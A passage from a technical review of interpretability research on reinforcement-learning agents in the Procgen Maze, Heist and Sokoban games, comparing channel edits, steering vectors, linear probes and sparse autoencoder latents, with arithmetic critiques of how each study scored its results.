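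On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with one activation set to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. Real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network has other ways to locate the cheese. The edits were less effective when the target was farther from the route to the top right corner.

### The cheese vector

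Mini and colleagues also tried an edit that did not require choosing any channels. With the mouse on its starting square, they ran the policy on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, then took the difference between the two sets of activations $A$:

$$v = A_{\text{cheese}} - A_{\text{no cheese}} .$$

This "cheese vector" has 32,768 entries, one for each activation in the layer. The researchers subtracted it at every step of a run. On the starting square, this by definition gives the activations for a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the activations are different and the subtraction may no longer give that result. Across 100 mazes, the subtraction lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03.

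Subtracting this vector seems to hide the cheese at one location rather than reduce the agent's desire for it. In many mazes the edited agent behaved as if there were no cheese, though in a few it behaved differently. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. If the vector represented desire for cheese, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more strongly, but adding it had almost no effect.

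They built a second vector for the top right corner by comparing each maze with a version in which an open path reached higher up. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

### Redundant, distributed and retargetable

Mini and colleagues describe the network's representation of its goal as redundant, distributed and retargetable. "Redundant" means several channels carry the same information. "Distributed" means no single channel accounts for the agent's behaviour, since editing eleven works better than editing one. "Retargetable" means changing the representation can send the agent somewhere else without further training.

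The evidence is stronger for some of the eleven channels than for others. Mini and colleagues also tested a subset of seven that they call "effective", which suggests that the other four contribute less to steering. Their detailed measurements of single-channel edits are for channel 55.

Redundancy is also close to the opposite of superposition. Here many channels hold one feature, so an SAE would have to combine them instead of separating features that share channels.

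### Other studies of the Maze agent

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a Maze network from the same source. They found maps of walls, paths and corners in its first convolutional layer, but none specific to the mouse or the cheese. In the second block, several maps were active around the mouse, but none was active only at the cheese.

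This seems to conflict with the eleven channels, which are in the same block. However, Trim and Grayston call the active region the cheese in the caption to these maps, but the mouse in the text, where they place it in the top right corner. The mouse normally starts in the bottom left, so they may have confused the two.

The agent also tended to move towards the top right. In one maze without cheese, it moved up with a probability of over 80%. In another, with the cheese in the bottom left, it moved right with a probability of 69%. These two mazes are examples of the bias, but two are too few to measure it.

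Trim and Grayston's other method is closer to an SAE. They treated the channel values at each grid position as one vector and clustered these vectors. In the first layer, the clusters corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. Combinations of channels separated the mouse and the cheese, which no single channel had picked out, as one would hope an SAE would. This success is modest because the cheese already has its own colour in the input image, and they had to look back at earlier images to recognise its vectors. Each type of corner split into four clusters, perhaps because a 3×3 filter can meet a corner in four positions. An SAE might produce four latents for each type of corner for the same reason.

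Clustering failed at the layer with the eleven channels. One algorithm put most positions into a single cluster and left the others on their own, and sorting by hand showed no clear pattern either. An SAE might still work there because it can have one latent active for a wall and another for the cheese beside it, whereas clustering gives each position only one label.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* applies procgen-tools, the code Mini and colleagues wrote for their study, to the last convolutional layer of the same network. The author compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. The total activation in channel 121 was high when the way led up. When the cheese was outside its training area, a high value often matched the route to the corner instead, and the agent usually still went up. In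 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, setting channel 121 to zero raised the rate at which the agent found it from 40% to 52%. This channel seems to represent the next move rather than an object, so it is a useful comparison for an SAE on that later layer.

### Scoring a latent against a channel

No one appears to have published an SAE trained on this network, with procgen-tools or otherwise, so the literature lacks the most direct test of whether an SAE recovers known goal-tracking channels.

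The scoring, at least, would be straightforward. Suppose an SAE reads the 128 channels at one position at a time and has an expansion factor of 4, which gives 512 latents. One way to compare latent $i$ with channel $c$ is by the cosine between the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ and the channel's axis $e_c$, a vector with 1 in place $c$ and 0 everywhere else:

$$\cos(d_i, e_c) = \frac{d_{i,c}}{\lVert d_i \rVert} .$$

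A cosine of 1 means that the latent affects only that channel. A random direction in 128 dimensions typically has a cosine of magnitude $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$ with a given channel. But researchers look for the best match, and the best match between 512 random directions and the eleven channels would reach about 0.3 by chance.

A second score is the correlation between the latent's activation map and the channel's, over all positions of many frames. This score depends on when the encoder activates the latent, whereas the cosine depends only on the decoder. The frames should come from mazes with the cheese in many different places, or a latent for the top right corner would also correlate with channel 55. For a baseline, one can project the activations onto a random direction, threshold the projection so that it is active as often as the latent, and correlate the resulting map with the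 channel's. This baseline may be well above zero because the channels correlate with one another.

The third comparison is of how the latent and the channel affect the agent's behaviour. The researcher raises the latent at one position and adds only the resulting change, a multiple of $d_i$, to the network's own activations, which keeps reconstruction errors out of the result. The researcher then makes separate edits of the same length, at the same position, to the channel and along a random direction, and computes the path probability to the target after each edit. To count as equivalent, the latent and the channel should steer the agent to the same squares and fail at the same ones. The Heist study, *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, comes closest to this comparison because it applied the same single-location edit to channels and latents.

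The first two scores can disagree badly when channels are redundant. Suppose each of the eleven channels reads 1 at the cheese and 0 elsewhere. Over four positions, with the cheese at the third, the map of channel 55 is (0, 0, 1, 0). Suppose also that a latent's direction has $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$ in each of the eleven channels and 0 in the other 117. The latent's map is (0, 0, 3.32, 0), and it reconstructs the cheese signal perfectly. Its correlation with channel 55 is 1, but its cosine is 0.30, no better than the best match expected by chance. Someone who checked only the cosine would wrongly conclude that the SAE had missed the cheese.

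The remedy is to compare the direction with the whole group $G$ of eleven channels:

$$\frac{1}{\lVert d_i \rVert}\sqrt{\sum_{c \in G} d_{i,c}^2} .$$

This gives 1 for the shared latent and about $\sqrt{11/128} \approx 0.29$ for a random direction.

The shared latent would probably do better than channel 55 in the behavioural test. Mini and colleagues steered the agent slightly better by editing all eleven channels by about 1 each than by editing channel 55 alone, even though the eleven-channel edit changed the activations less overall (a vector of length $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$, compared with about 5.5).

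### One shared latent or several

Training an SAE with an L1 penalty should favor the shared latent. In the same example, the penalty at the cheese would be 11 with a separate latent for each channel and 3.32 with the shared one, for the same reconstruction. Top-K training would also favor sharing, because the shared latent would use one of the $K$ active latents instead of eleven. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes the same pattern in robot policies, where a quantity such as the gripper action is spread over several coordinates and one SAE direction can reconstruct it.

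Near-copies are also possible. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage exact duplicates, because two latents with the same direction that each supply half the value incur the same total penalty as one that supplies it all. Top-K does discourage them, because the second copy takes up one of the K slots for active latents.

Near-copies could also reflect real differences between the channels. One map might peak slightly to the left of the cheese and another slightly to the right, and Mini and colleagues noticed that edits to channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze. No single direction would then fit everywhere, so the SAE could reduce its error by using one latent for cheese near the corner and another for cheese far from it. Their directions would be similar, and a researcher who looked only at cosine similarity might dismiss them as duplicates.

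An SAE might also learn no cheese latent. The clearly positive values that mark the cheese cover only a small patch of the grid, so an SAE with a strong penalty might leave them out and still explain most of the variance.

A single latent that combined the eleven channels would be convenient but would add little to what Mini and colleagues learned by looking through 128 maps. A latent that steered the agent better than all eleven channels together, as real cheese does, would be more interesting. All of the network's information about the cheese passes through this layer, so the missing information must be in the other 117 channels or in details of the eleven maps that a one-point edit does not reproduce.

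## Heist: autoencoders on an agent with four successive targets

Unlike the Maze agent, which has one object to find, an agent in Heist has to fetch up to three keys in turn before it can reach a gem, so it needs to represent which object comes next as well as where things are. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, studied how such an agent picks its target. It is apparently the only work to have trained SAEs on the convolutional layers of a Procgen agent. The author is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the funding site Manifund describes an MPhil there under Shock on the interpretability of reinforcement-learning models.

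The SAEs revealed nothing that the channels had not already shown. The author concluded that the network uses the same channels for all four objects, and that this sharing is not a by-product of squeezing many features into few dimensions. The channel findings are interesting in their own right, but the SAEs support them less than the author suggests.

### The game and the agent

In Heist, the gem lies behind up to three coloured locks, and the keys always come in the order blue, green, red. *EnvGen* (2024), which trained agents on levels designed by a language model, describes this order as strict, meaning that the agent can't open the green lock until it has opened the blue one. Only the gem earns a reward, so the agent has to learn the value of the blue key from a reward that may not come until it has collected two more keys and reached the gem.

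The fixed order makes the agent's activations harder to interpret. In ordinary play, "the green key is next" nearly always coincides with "the blue key is gone", "the blue lock is open" and "the agent has already visited the first part of the maze". A channel that changes when the agent picks up the blue key could be responding to any of these.

The agent uses the reduced network from *Understanding RL Vision*. The author trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps, until it averaged a reward of 9.99 out of 10, and saved 60 checkpoints. Most of the results come from one checkpoint. The relevant layers are the convolutional layers conv1a, conv2a, conv3a and conv4a, followed by the fully connected layers fc1, fc2 and fc3. The output of conv4a has 32 channels on an 8×8 grid, or 2,048 values per frame.

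### One walk with four different targets

The first experiment used a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. The author ran the policy once and recorded four frames at every step, differing only in whether the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. The thesis calls these objects entities. For each channel, the author averaged the activations over all positions at each step, which gives one curve per entity.

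The four curves in a channel had nearly the same shape but ran at different heights. Their average correlation was 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. Each of the channels that varied most between entities was active for all four, at a different level for each. Among these channels, the author found no pattern of one responding to the blue key and another to the gem. On this interpretation, the network encodes the entity by how strongly a channel activates.

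The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the agent takes the same walk in all four versions and everything in the frame except the target changes in the same way. Suppose a channel's average climbs from 0 to 10 as the agent moves, and a blue key adds 1 throughout while the other entities add nothing. The channel's four curves would have a correlation of exactly 1, even though it responds to no entity except the blue key. Repeating the walk with nothing at the end of the arm would show how much of the correlation comes from the walk alone. The author's summary of the thesis gives no figure for this.

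Averaging over positions also hides where a difference comes from. On an 8×8 grid, an increase of 6.4 at one position raises the average by 0.1, and so does an increase of 0.1 everywhere, so a strong response to the key itself can produce the same average as a faint change across the whole maze. The heights of the curves are therefore the useful part of this experiment. They show that single channels distinguish several entities, but not how the channels do so.

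### A constant that changes the target

If the level of activation determines the target, shifting the level should change the target. The author tested this in a cross-shaped maze with one entity in each arm, placed at random, and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. Even here it went for the blue key 93% of the time. The author then added one constant to every activation in a layer, the same for all channels and positions, and tried many values of the constant:

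| Layer | Constant added | Target | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |

In conv1a, the best constant sent the agent to the gem in 50% of runs. The agent could still navigate, although it more often collected nothing at extreme values. The author found this method far more precise than the steering vectors that Mini and colleagues used in Maze.

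It seems odd that an edit with no information about location can send the agent to a particular key wherever it lies. Part of the answer may be in the arithmetic. Let $x$ hold the 2,048 activations of conv4a, and let $W$ and $b$ be the weights and biases of the next layer. If no other operation comes between the two layers, adding a constant $c$ gives

$$W(x + c\mathbf{1}) + b = Wx + (b + cW\mathbf{1}),$$

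where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The edit then amounts to a fixed change in the next layer's biases, identical in every frame. The positions of the keys are still in $Wx$, so the agent can still find them, and the new biases change what it does with them. If a ReLU comes in between, the constant +4.8 also switches on every unit whose value lay between −4.8 and 0.

The result also rules out the simplest form of magnitude coding, in which each key's activation encodes its priority and the agent heads for the key with the highest activation. Under that scheme, adding the same constant to every key's activation would not change their ranking, so the agent would still have gone for the blue key. The later layers must respond to the activation levels in some less direct way.

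The author's explanation is that activations are strongly negative early in an episode and rise as the agent collects things, so adding a positive constant imitates a later stage of the game. This fits the switch from the blue key to the green key. It also implies that larger constants should lead to the red key and then the gem, but in conv4a the red key requires a negative constant. The author is unsure why and suggests that the signal may wrap around. In conv2a, a positive constant does lead to the red key, and the author concedes that it is hard to predict which value will produce which target. Because the best values were chosen from many, their results partly reflect that selection, but a rise to 94% for the green key is far too large to be explained this way.

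### Regions still to be visited

Over complete episodes, the channel averages jumped upwards each time the agent collected an entity. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end. The activation maps showed that this happened because strongly negative values lay along the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go, and the values around an entity moved close to zero when the agent collected it. The thesis calls this spatial gating.

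To test it, the author set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross maze. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the fourth arm in 100% of cases. It still avoided the cleared arms when the author shuffled the entities among the four arms. Using 13 of the 32 channels was enough for this, and removing one of those 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

The author describes the negative values both as marks on places worth visiting and as suppressing future targets. The experiment supports the first description. If negative values suppressed a target, setting them to zero should have attracted the agent, but it kept the agent away. Zero is also roughly the value a region takes once the agent has finished there, so the edit may have marked those arms as finished for the later layers.

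However, the 100% result does not show that the negative values cause the agent's behavior. Setting a region to zero erases everything the layer holds about that region, including any positive signal for a key, so a network with a separate channel for each entity would probably avoid the cleared arms too. The 13 channels could also be three or four dedicated channels for each of the four entities, so their number does not show that entities share channels. The 25% loss is about what one might expect if the removed channel handled one of the four entities. Success rates broken down by entity would show whether the channels are shared.

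The position of the ReLU also matters. This network follows the CoinRun network that Hilton and colleagues analysed, but their activations had already passed through a ReLU and so had no negative values. The Heist activations include negative values, so they must have been recorded before a ReLU. If a ReLU is then applied before the next layer, that layer receives 0 whether the original value was −12.6 or −0.8. In that case, the jump would be a reliable sign of the agent's progress that the agent doesn't use, and the edit would work by erasing positive values. The author's summary doesn't specify the order of these steps.

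### What the probes could read

The author also trained linear probes on each layer, to name the current target and the direction in which the agent should move:

| Probe for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

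The author describes this as two phases, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into movement. The evidence for the second phase is weaker, because direction can be read almost as accurately from conv3a (63.6%) as from any later layer, and accuracy dips in conv4a. But the fixed order of the keys helps the target probe, which could predict the target from which keys are missing.

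The figure for conv1a looks like a fault in the probe. The author reports that single channels in this layer detect particular entities with more than 90% accuracy, five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. A linear probe on the whole layer can use all of those channels, so it should detect each entity at least as well as the best single channel does. The probe may have failed to train on so many inputs, or the single-channel scores may measure something easier, such as whether a key is on the screen at all.

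If those detectors are real, the network does have dedicated channels, but in an earlier layer than those the author searched with SAEs. Conv1a would then have been a useful test of the method. If an SAE failed to find separate latents for the keys there, SAE results would be weak evidence about whether conv4a has any.

The thesis contrasts the shared channels in Heist with the eleven goal-tracking channels in Maze and suggests that agents with several goals represent them differently from agents with one. That may be right, but the two agents differ in more than their number of goals. The Maze network is several times deeper and has 128 channels in the layer studied, compared with 32 in Heist. The agents also trained on different sets of levels. A Heist agent with the larger network would be a fairer comparison, and the thesis names replication in other architectures as the most important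 next step.

### The autoencoders

The author trained five SAEs on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a, to see whether they would separate the entities. Each SAE took the 32 channel values at one position as input and had 128 latents, an expansion factor of 4. The L1 penalty in the loss multiplied each latent's value $z_i$ by the length of its direction $d_i$. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ started low and rose during training. Without this warm-up, the penalty can push latents to zero before they have learned anything useful.

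The SAEs' reconstructions explained nearly 100% of the variance, and the agent kept 102% of its performance when they replaced the activations of conv3a and 99.6% when they replaced those of conv4a. The 102% cannot be relative to the trained agent's reported average of 9.99, because the maximum in Heist is 10 and 102% of 9.99 would be 10.19. The unedited agent must have averaged 9.8 or less in that comparison, perhaps because it ran on fewer levels. The author's summary gives neither the baseline nor the spread across the five SAEs.

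The author used patching to find out what the latents represented. In a maze with the four entities at the ends of different arms, the author set one channel to a chosen value at one position and recorded which entity the agent went for. After trying many values, the author did the same with the latents. The author reasoned that an SAE should learn one latent for each entity if the network naturally represented them separately.

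Single channels in conv4a redirected the agent to several entities, each within its own range of values. Among the 37 most successful of conv4a's latents, individual latents also sent the agent to more than one entity, at different magnitudes. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, and researchers usually hope that an SAE will split it, as Gorton found with a unit for two very different curves. Under the heading "SAEs confirm this isn't polysemanticity", the author concludes that the shared coding is fundamental to the network.

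The author cautions that most of the successful edits used values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they exploit the network's weights instead of imitating how it normally operates. This threshold is less extreme than it sounds, because most positions contain no target. If a channel were strongly active only at the one position in 64 that holds the target, about one frame in 16 would contain a value above the threshold. But values well beyond it would be abnormal even at a target. The author considers the experiment that set regions to zero better causal evidence, because zero is within the normal range.

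Extreme values could also produce the reported pattern by themselves. Changing latent $i$ from $z_i$ to $v$ adds $(v - z_i)\,d_i$ to the activations at that position. Increasing $v$ pushes units in the next layer past their thresholds one after another, and each crossing can change the agent's choice. Nearly any direction might therefore steer the agent toward different entities at different magnitudes, whether or not the network uses that direction to represent them. Repeating the experiment with random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to the channels and latents.

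Another, simpler explanation is that the shared latents just mean "go here", like channel 55 in Maze. In the author's example, the agent walks towards the position where the activation was raised. Such a latent would lead the agent to the blue key when raised at the end of one arm and to the gem when raised at the end of another. The different ranges might then reflect how strongly the agent's usual preference for the blue key works against each destination. Swapping the entities while keeping the edit fixed would distinguish the two explanations. The author did this swap when clearing regions but does not report doing it for the latents.

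### What an SAE does with a magnitude code

Even if the network does code entities by magnitude, SAEs are a poor way to show it. Suppose the blue key, green key, red key and gem produce activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 along a single direction $d$ of length 1. If one latent with direction $d$ represents all four, the L1 penalty averages 2.5 when the entities are equally common. If each entity has its own latent, all four latents still need direction $d$, because the activations all lie along it, and their values are unchanged, so the average penalty is also 2.5. The loss therefore doesn't favor separating the entities.

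The encoder could not separate them anyway. When the activation is $a\,d$, a latent's value before the ReLU has the form $\alpha a + \beta$, a straight line in $a$. A latent for the green key alone would need

$$2\alpha + \beta > 0, \qquad \alpha + \beta \le 0, \qquad 3\alpha + \beta \le 0 .$$

Adding the last two conditions and dividing by 2 gives $2\alpha + \beta \le 0$, which contradicts the first. So a latent can be active above or below some level, but not only at intermediate levels.

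The policy may still distinguish all four entities, and a linear probe can too. The probe gives each entity $k$, numbered from 1 to 4, the score $ka - k^2/2$ and picks the highest. For $a = 2$ the scores are 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0, so it correctly picks the green key. We would therefore see both high probe accuracy and no green-key latent if the network treated the entities as distinct but stored the distinction as an amount.

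The problem arises because people want SAEs to find interpretable features, which Peng and colleagues define as features whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A quantity that means "blue key" at one value and "green key" at another does not fit that definition. Its latent would look polysemantic under any scheme based only on whether it is active.

Shrinkage from the L1 penalty can also damage such a code. In the simplest case, with one latent whose direction has length 1, it lowers the value by $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a red key at level 3 is reconstructed at level 2, the green key's level. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues address this kind of bias in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by determining which latents are active separately from estimating how active they are. The Heist SAEs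 probably shrank the values very little, given how well the agent played with their reconstructions.

The argument has a limit, because entities that share channels do not always share a direction. Suppose that two channels have activations (1, 3) for a blue key, (3, 3) for a green key and (3, 1) for a red key. Both channels are active for all three keys, so neither detects a particular one. But the three vectors point in different directions, so an SAE can lower its penalty by separating them. The penalties are 4, 6 and 4 with one latent per channel. With one latent per key, they are the lengths of the vectors, about 3.16, 4.24 and 3.16, which is 21% to 29% less. An encoder can also separate the keys. For example, a latent that is active only when the sum of the two channels exceeds 4 responds to the green key alone.

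A properly sparse SAE could therefore distinguish these two cases. If it learned no separate latents for the entities, that would suggest that they do lie along one line. A more direct check, without an SAE, would be to take the frames from the T-shaped maze, subtract the activations for an empty arm from those for each entity, and see whether the four differences are multiples of one vector. The correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 do not test this, because they compare each channel only with itself over time.

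### Whether the SAEs copied the channels

Whether these SAEs were sparse enough to support that conclusion is doubtful. With 64 latents, a positive and a negative one for each of the 32 channels, an SAE can simply copy the layer, because any number is the difference of two non-negative ones:

$$x_c = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_c).$$

Three channels with values of −12.6, 3 and 0 activate two latents, at 12.6 and 3, and the decoder returns the original three values exactly. The Heist SAEs had 128 latents, twice as many as are needed to copy the channels.

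Such an SAE would match most of the results in the thesis. It would explain 100% of the variance, and the agent would keep 100% of its performance, apart from chance variation. Half of the latents would redirect the agent just as the channels do at positive values, since setting a latent would be the same edit as setting its channel. The latents would also show the same differences in level between stages of the game. The author takes this match as a sign that the pattern survives "radically different representation schemes", but that inference fails if the SAE copied the channels, because both sets of results would then come from the same representation.

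A copy could use any 32 independent directions, not just the individual channels, with a positive and a negative latent for each. The latents would then be arbitrary blends of channels, and most would presumably respond to several entities. That too would look like a failure to find one latent per entity.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the sparsity penalty is meant to prevent this kind of identity mapping. Whether it does depends on its strength. In the example with three entities, separate latents have the lower loss under any penalty above zero. But a weak penalty pushes the SAE only slightly away from a solution that already reconstructs well, and training may end before the SAE leaves it. The warm-up adds to this risk because the SAE first learns to reconstruct while the penalty is low. Variance explained near 100% is a sign that the penalty stayed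 small compared with the activations, though it doesn't prove that the SAE copied anything.

The author's summary doesn't report L0, the value of $\lambda$ or the number of dead latents. L0 would be the most useful of these. Hardly any channel is exactly zero before a ReLU, so an autoencoder that copied its input would have an L0 close to 32.

The decoder directions would also help show whether the SAE copied single channels. If it did, each active latent's direction would have a cosine near 1 or −1 with one channel's axis. For a random direction in 32 dimensions, the cosine with the closest axis is typically about 0.4 in magnitude. The author trained five SAEs per layer to check robustness, but the summary does not mention matching their latents with one another. Even a close match would not rule out copying, since five SAEs that all copied the channels would match perfectly.

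A further control would be to train an SAE on a Heist network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with language models and found that, in many settings, common quality scores were about as good for random networks as for trained ones. A random Heist network has learned nothing about keys, so a score that is similar for both networks is weak evidence of how the trained agent represents them.

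## Sokoban: autoencoders on a recurrent planning agent

The Heist SAEs may have copied the agent's channels, because the ones used for the reported results had no limit on how many latents could be active at once. SAEs trained on a Sokoban agent had less opportunity to do this, since Top-K limited them to 16 active latents for 32 channels. The researchers also scored latents, single channels and labelled probes on the same properties. The chosen latent did worse than a single channel on six of the seven properties and almost equally well on the seventh. Even so, the researchers first found four of those channels through an SAE.

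### The game and the network

The Sokoban levels in these studies are 10×10 grids with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner is permanently stuck. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) introduced the agent in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Later versions of the paper, with more authors and retitled *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, added the probes and the SAEs. The network is a DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), a design from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It has 1.29 million parameters and is called DRC(3,3) because it has three layers and runs them three times before every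 move. After 2 billion training steps, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 42.8% of hard ones.

Each layer keeps a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$, and updates both on every run:

$$c \leftarrow f \odot c + i \odot j, \qquad h \leftarrow o \odot \tanh(c).$$

The gates $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ are grids the same size as $h$. The layer computes them with 3×3 filters from the current frame, the previous layer's output and its own previous hidden state. Since $o$ and $\tanh(c)$ both lie between −1 and 1, so does $h$, and a channel can carry information in both negative and positive values.

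The agent's input has one pixel per board square, and its hidden state has one position per square. An SAE applied to one position therefore takes in the network's activity at a single square. This match is closer than in Heist, where the grid is coarser.

### Reading and editing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside another DRC. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The plans they found influenced the agent's actions and formed in a way that resembled bidirectional search, which works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

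Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on their own network, and it reached an F1 of 86.4%. They then edited the hidden state along the probe's directions to make the agent push a box a different way. A given alternative direction worked a little under half of the time, and at least one of the three alternatives worked in 82.5% of cases. The edits tended to fail where the push would trap the box against a wall. Editing with a probe for the agent's own path worked in only 20.7% of cases, even when success in any alternative direction counted.

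The plan takes time to form. When the researchers showed the network the first frame for six extra steps before letting it move, it solved 81.3% of medium-difficulty levels instead of 76.6%. The probe's predictions of upcoming box moves also became more accurate during those steps.

### Training the autoencoders

The researchers trained a separate SAE for each layer, on the 32 hidden-state values at one square. They searched over $K$ values of 4, 8, 12 and 16, expansion factors of 16, 32 and 64, and five learning rates, for 60 possible combinations per layer. From these they picked an SAE that explained more than 90% of the variance and whose latents looked interpretable.

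The hidden state was a sensible choice of input. In later tests on the same network, replacing the hidden state with its average left the agent unable to solve any level, while replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step lowered the solve rate by about 21%.

All the published latents come from the last layer's SAE, which uses $K$ = 8. The smallest expansion factor in the search gives 512 latents, four times as many as in Heist. This SAE probably had 512 latents, because the seven described in the paper are all numbered below 386. If it had 1,024, seven latents picked at random would all be among the first 512 less than 1% of the time.

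With eight active latents, the SAE cannot copy all 32 channels, but it could copy the eight largest at each square. The researchers released their SAEs, so anyone can check this by computing the cosine between each latent's direction and the axis of the matching channel. No one appears to have published the result.

### Latents against channels

In the table, L3C17 means channel 17 of layer 3. "Unsolved" covers empty targets and boxes that are not on a target, and "solved" means a target with a box on it. The last four rows are about the agent's next move, and the researchers trained probes only for those rows. All scores are percentages.

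| Property | Channel | Channel F1 | Latent F1 | Probe F1 | Channel precision | Latent precision | Channel recall | Latent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | L3C17 | 97.8 | 98.0 | – | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| Unsolved | L3C7 | 92.8 | 90.7 | – | 94.9 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 86.6 |
| Solved | L3C7, negative | 93.0 | 91.6 | – | 91.6 | 91.7 | 94.6 | 91.5 |
| Up | L3C29 | 91.7 | 84.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.9 | 88.1 | 76.2 |
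| Down | L3C8 | 88.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 80.8 | 79.1 |
| Left | L3C27 | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 96.1 | 84.6 | 63.2 |
| Right | L3C3 | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 97.0 | 94.6 | 86.9 | 78.5 |

The differences are small for the first three properties, and with only one SAE and one network, we can't tell how much they would vary between training runs. For the next move, the latents' F1 is on average 5.9 points lower than the channels'. The gap comes from recall, which averages 74.3% for the latents and 85.1% for the channels. The latents' precision is slightly higher, at 95.7% compared with 94.2%.

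Both the channel and the latent for targets are active one square away from the target, so the researchers shifted the maps before scoring them. Without the shift, an almost perfect target detector would have scored near zero. Anyone who scores latents in a convolutional agent should try small shifts before deciding that a latent matches nothing.

### Why the move latents miss cases

Top-K itself may cause some of the misses, because it limits how many latents can be active at each square. The channel for "up" has no such limit. The network spreads its next move over the whole board, so the correct answer is the same at every square. But the network has more to represent at a square that also holds a box, a target and part of a route than at bare floor. If nine latents would be positive at such a square and the one for "up" is the smallest, an SAE with $K$ = 8 sets it to zero, and no threshold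 can recover it.

An SAE with many latents may also split one feature among several of them, for instance with one latent for "left" on floor squares and another for "left" on walls. Each would be precise but miss the cases the other covers. The published latent for "left" fits this pattern, since its precision is more than ten points above the channel's and its recall is more than twenty points below. If the feature is split this way, other latents cover the cases it misses, and counting a square as positive when any of the "left" latents is active would restore the recall.

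Misses at single squares seem to occur together, so averaging over the board may not be enough to read the move. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers combined the probes' readings over all squares, mainly by averaging, and predicted the network's move with 83% accuracy. They had expected higher accuracy from probes with F1 scores around 90%. It was probably lower because the probes tend to fail on many squares of the same frame, perhaps when the network doesn't strongly favor one move. The same may be true of the latents.

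The probe results also show that the SAE had little room to improve on single channels. A linear probe can use any weighted sum of the 32 channels. A latent's value before Top-K is also a weighted sum of them, plus a constant, so a well-trained probe's score is a rough ceiling for any latent. The probe beat the best single channel by at most half a point for up, left and right, and by about three points for down. The comparison therefore reveals more about how the network stores its next move than about SAEs in general.

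### One channel, two latents

Channel L3C7 is positive at unsolved boxes and targets and negative at solved ones. SAE latents cannot be negative, so the SAE represents the unsolved and solved cases with one latent each.

This is the simplest arrangement in the toy model of superposition, where two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. They can share it safely because a square cannot be both solved and unsolved. The pair could equally be described as a single feature with three states: unsolved, irrelevant and solved. Either way, the SAE separated the two meanings without labels, as it should, but the sign of the channel separates them slightly better, so the SAE adds little here.

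One practical advantage of the SAE's version is that a person looking for positive activations cannot overlook half of the channel. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) labelled every channel of the same network by hand in *Interpreting learned search* (since renamed *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*), but their label for L3C7 mentions only unsolved boxes and targets.

Those labels also show that a channel with a high F1 can have more than one use. L3C17, the target channel, takes values around +0.75 at targets and around −0.3 at squares where boxes will later pass. L3C3, the channel for moving right, also carries traces of future box moves. The F1 for "target" doesn't measure L3C17's second use, because the weaker negative values never count as detections. The SAE might have a separate latent for those box routes, but the published comparison has no row for one.

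### What the researchers used the SAE for

The earlier version gives the SAE a larger role. The researchers inspected an SAE and found that the last layer represents the next move. They noticed only afterwards that single channels held the same information, and concluded that for these features SAEs "actually worsened interpretability". The latest version moves the comparison to an appendix, which omits the order of the two findings.

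The network's final layers accept only 10×10 boards, but its convolutional part can process a board of any size. Because the next move was readable at every square, the researchers replaced the final layers with a readout that combined the four move probes using seven parameters. The altered agent solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions, although the network had trained only on 10×10 boards.

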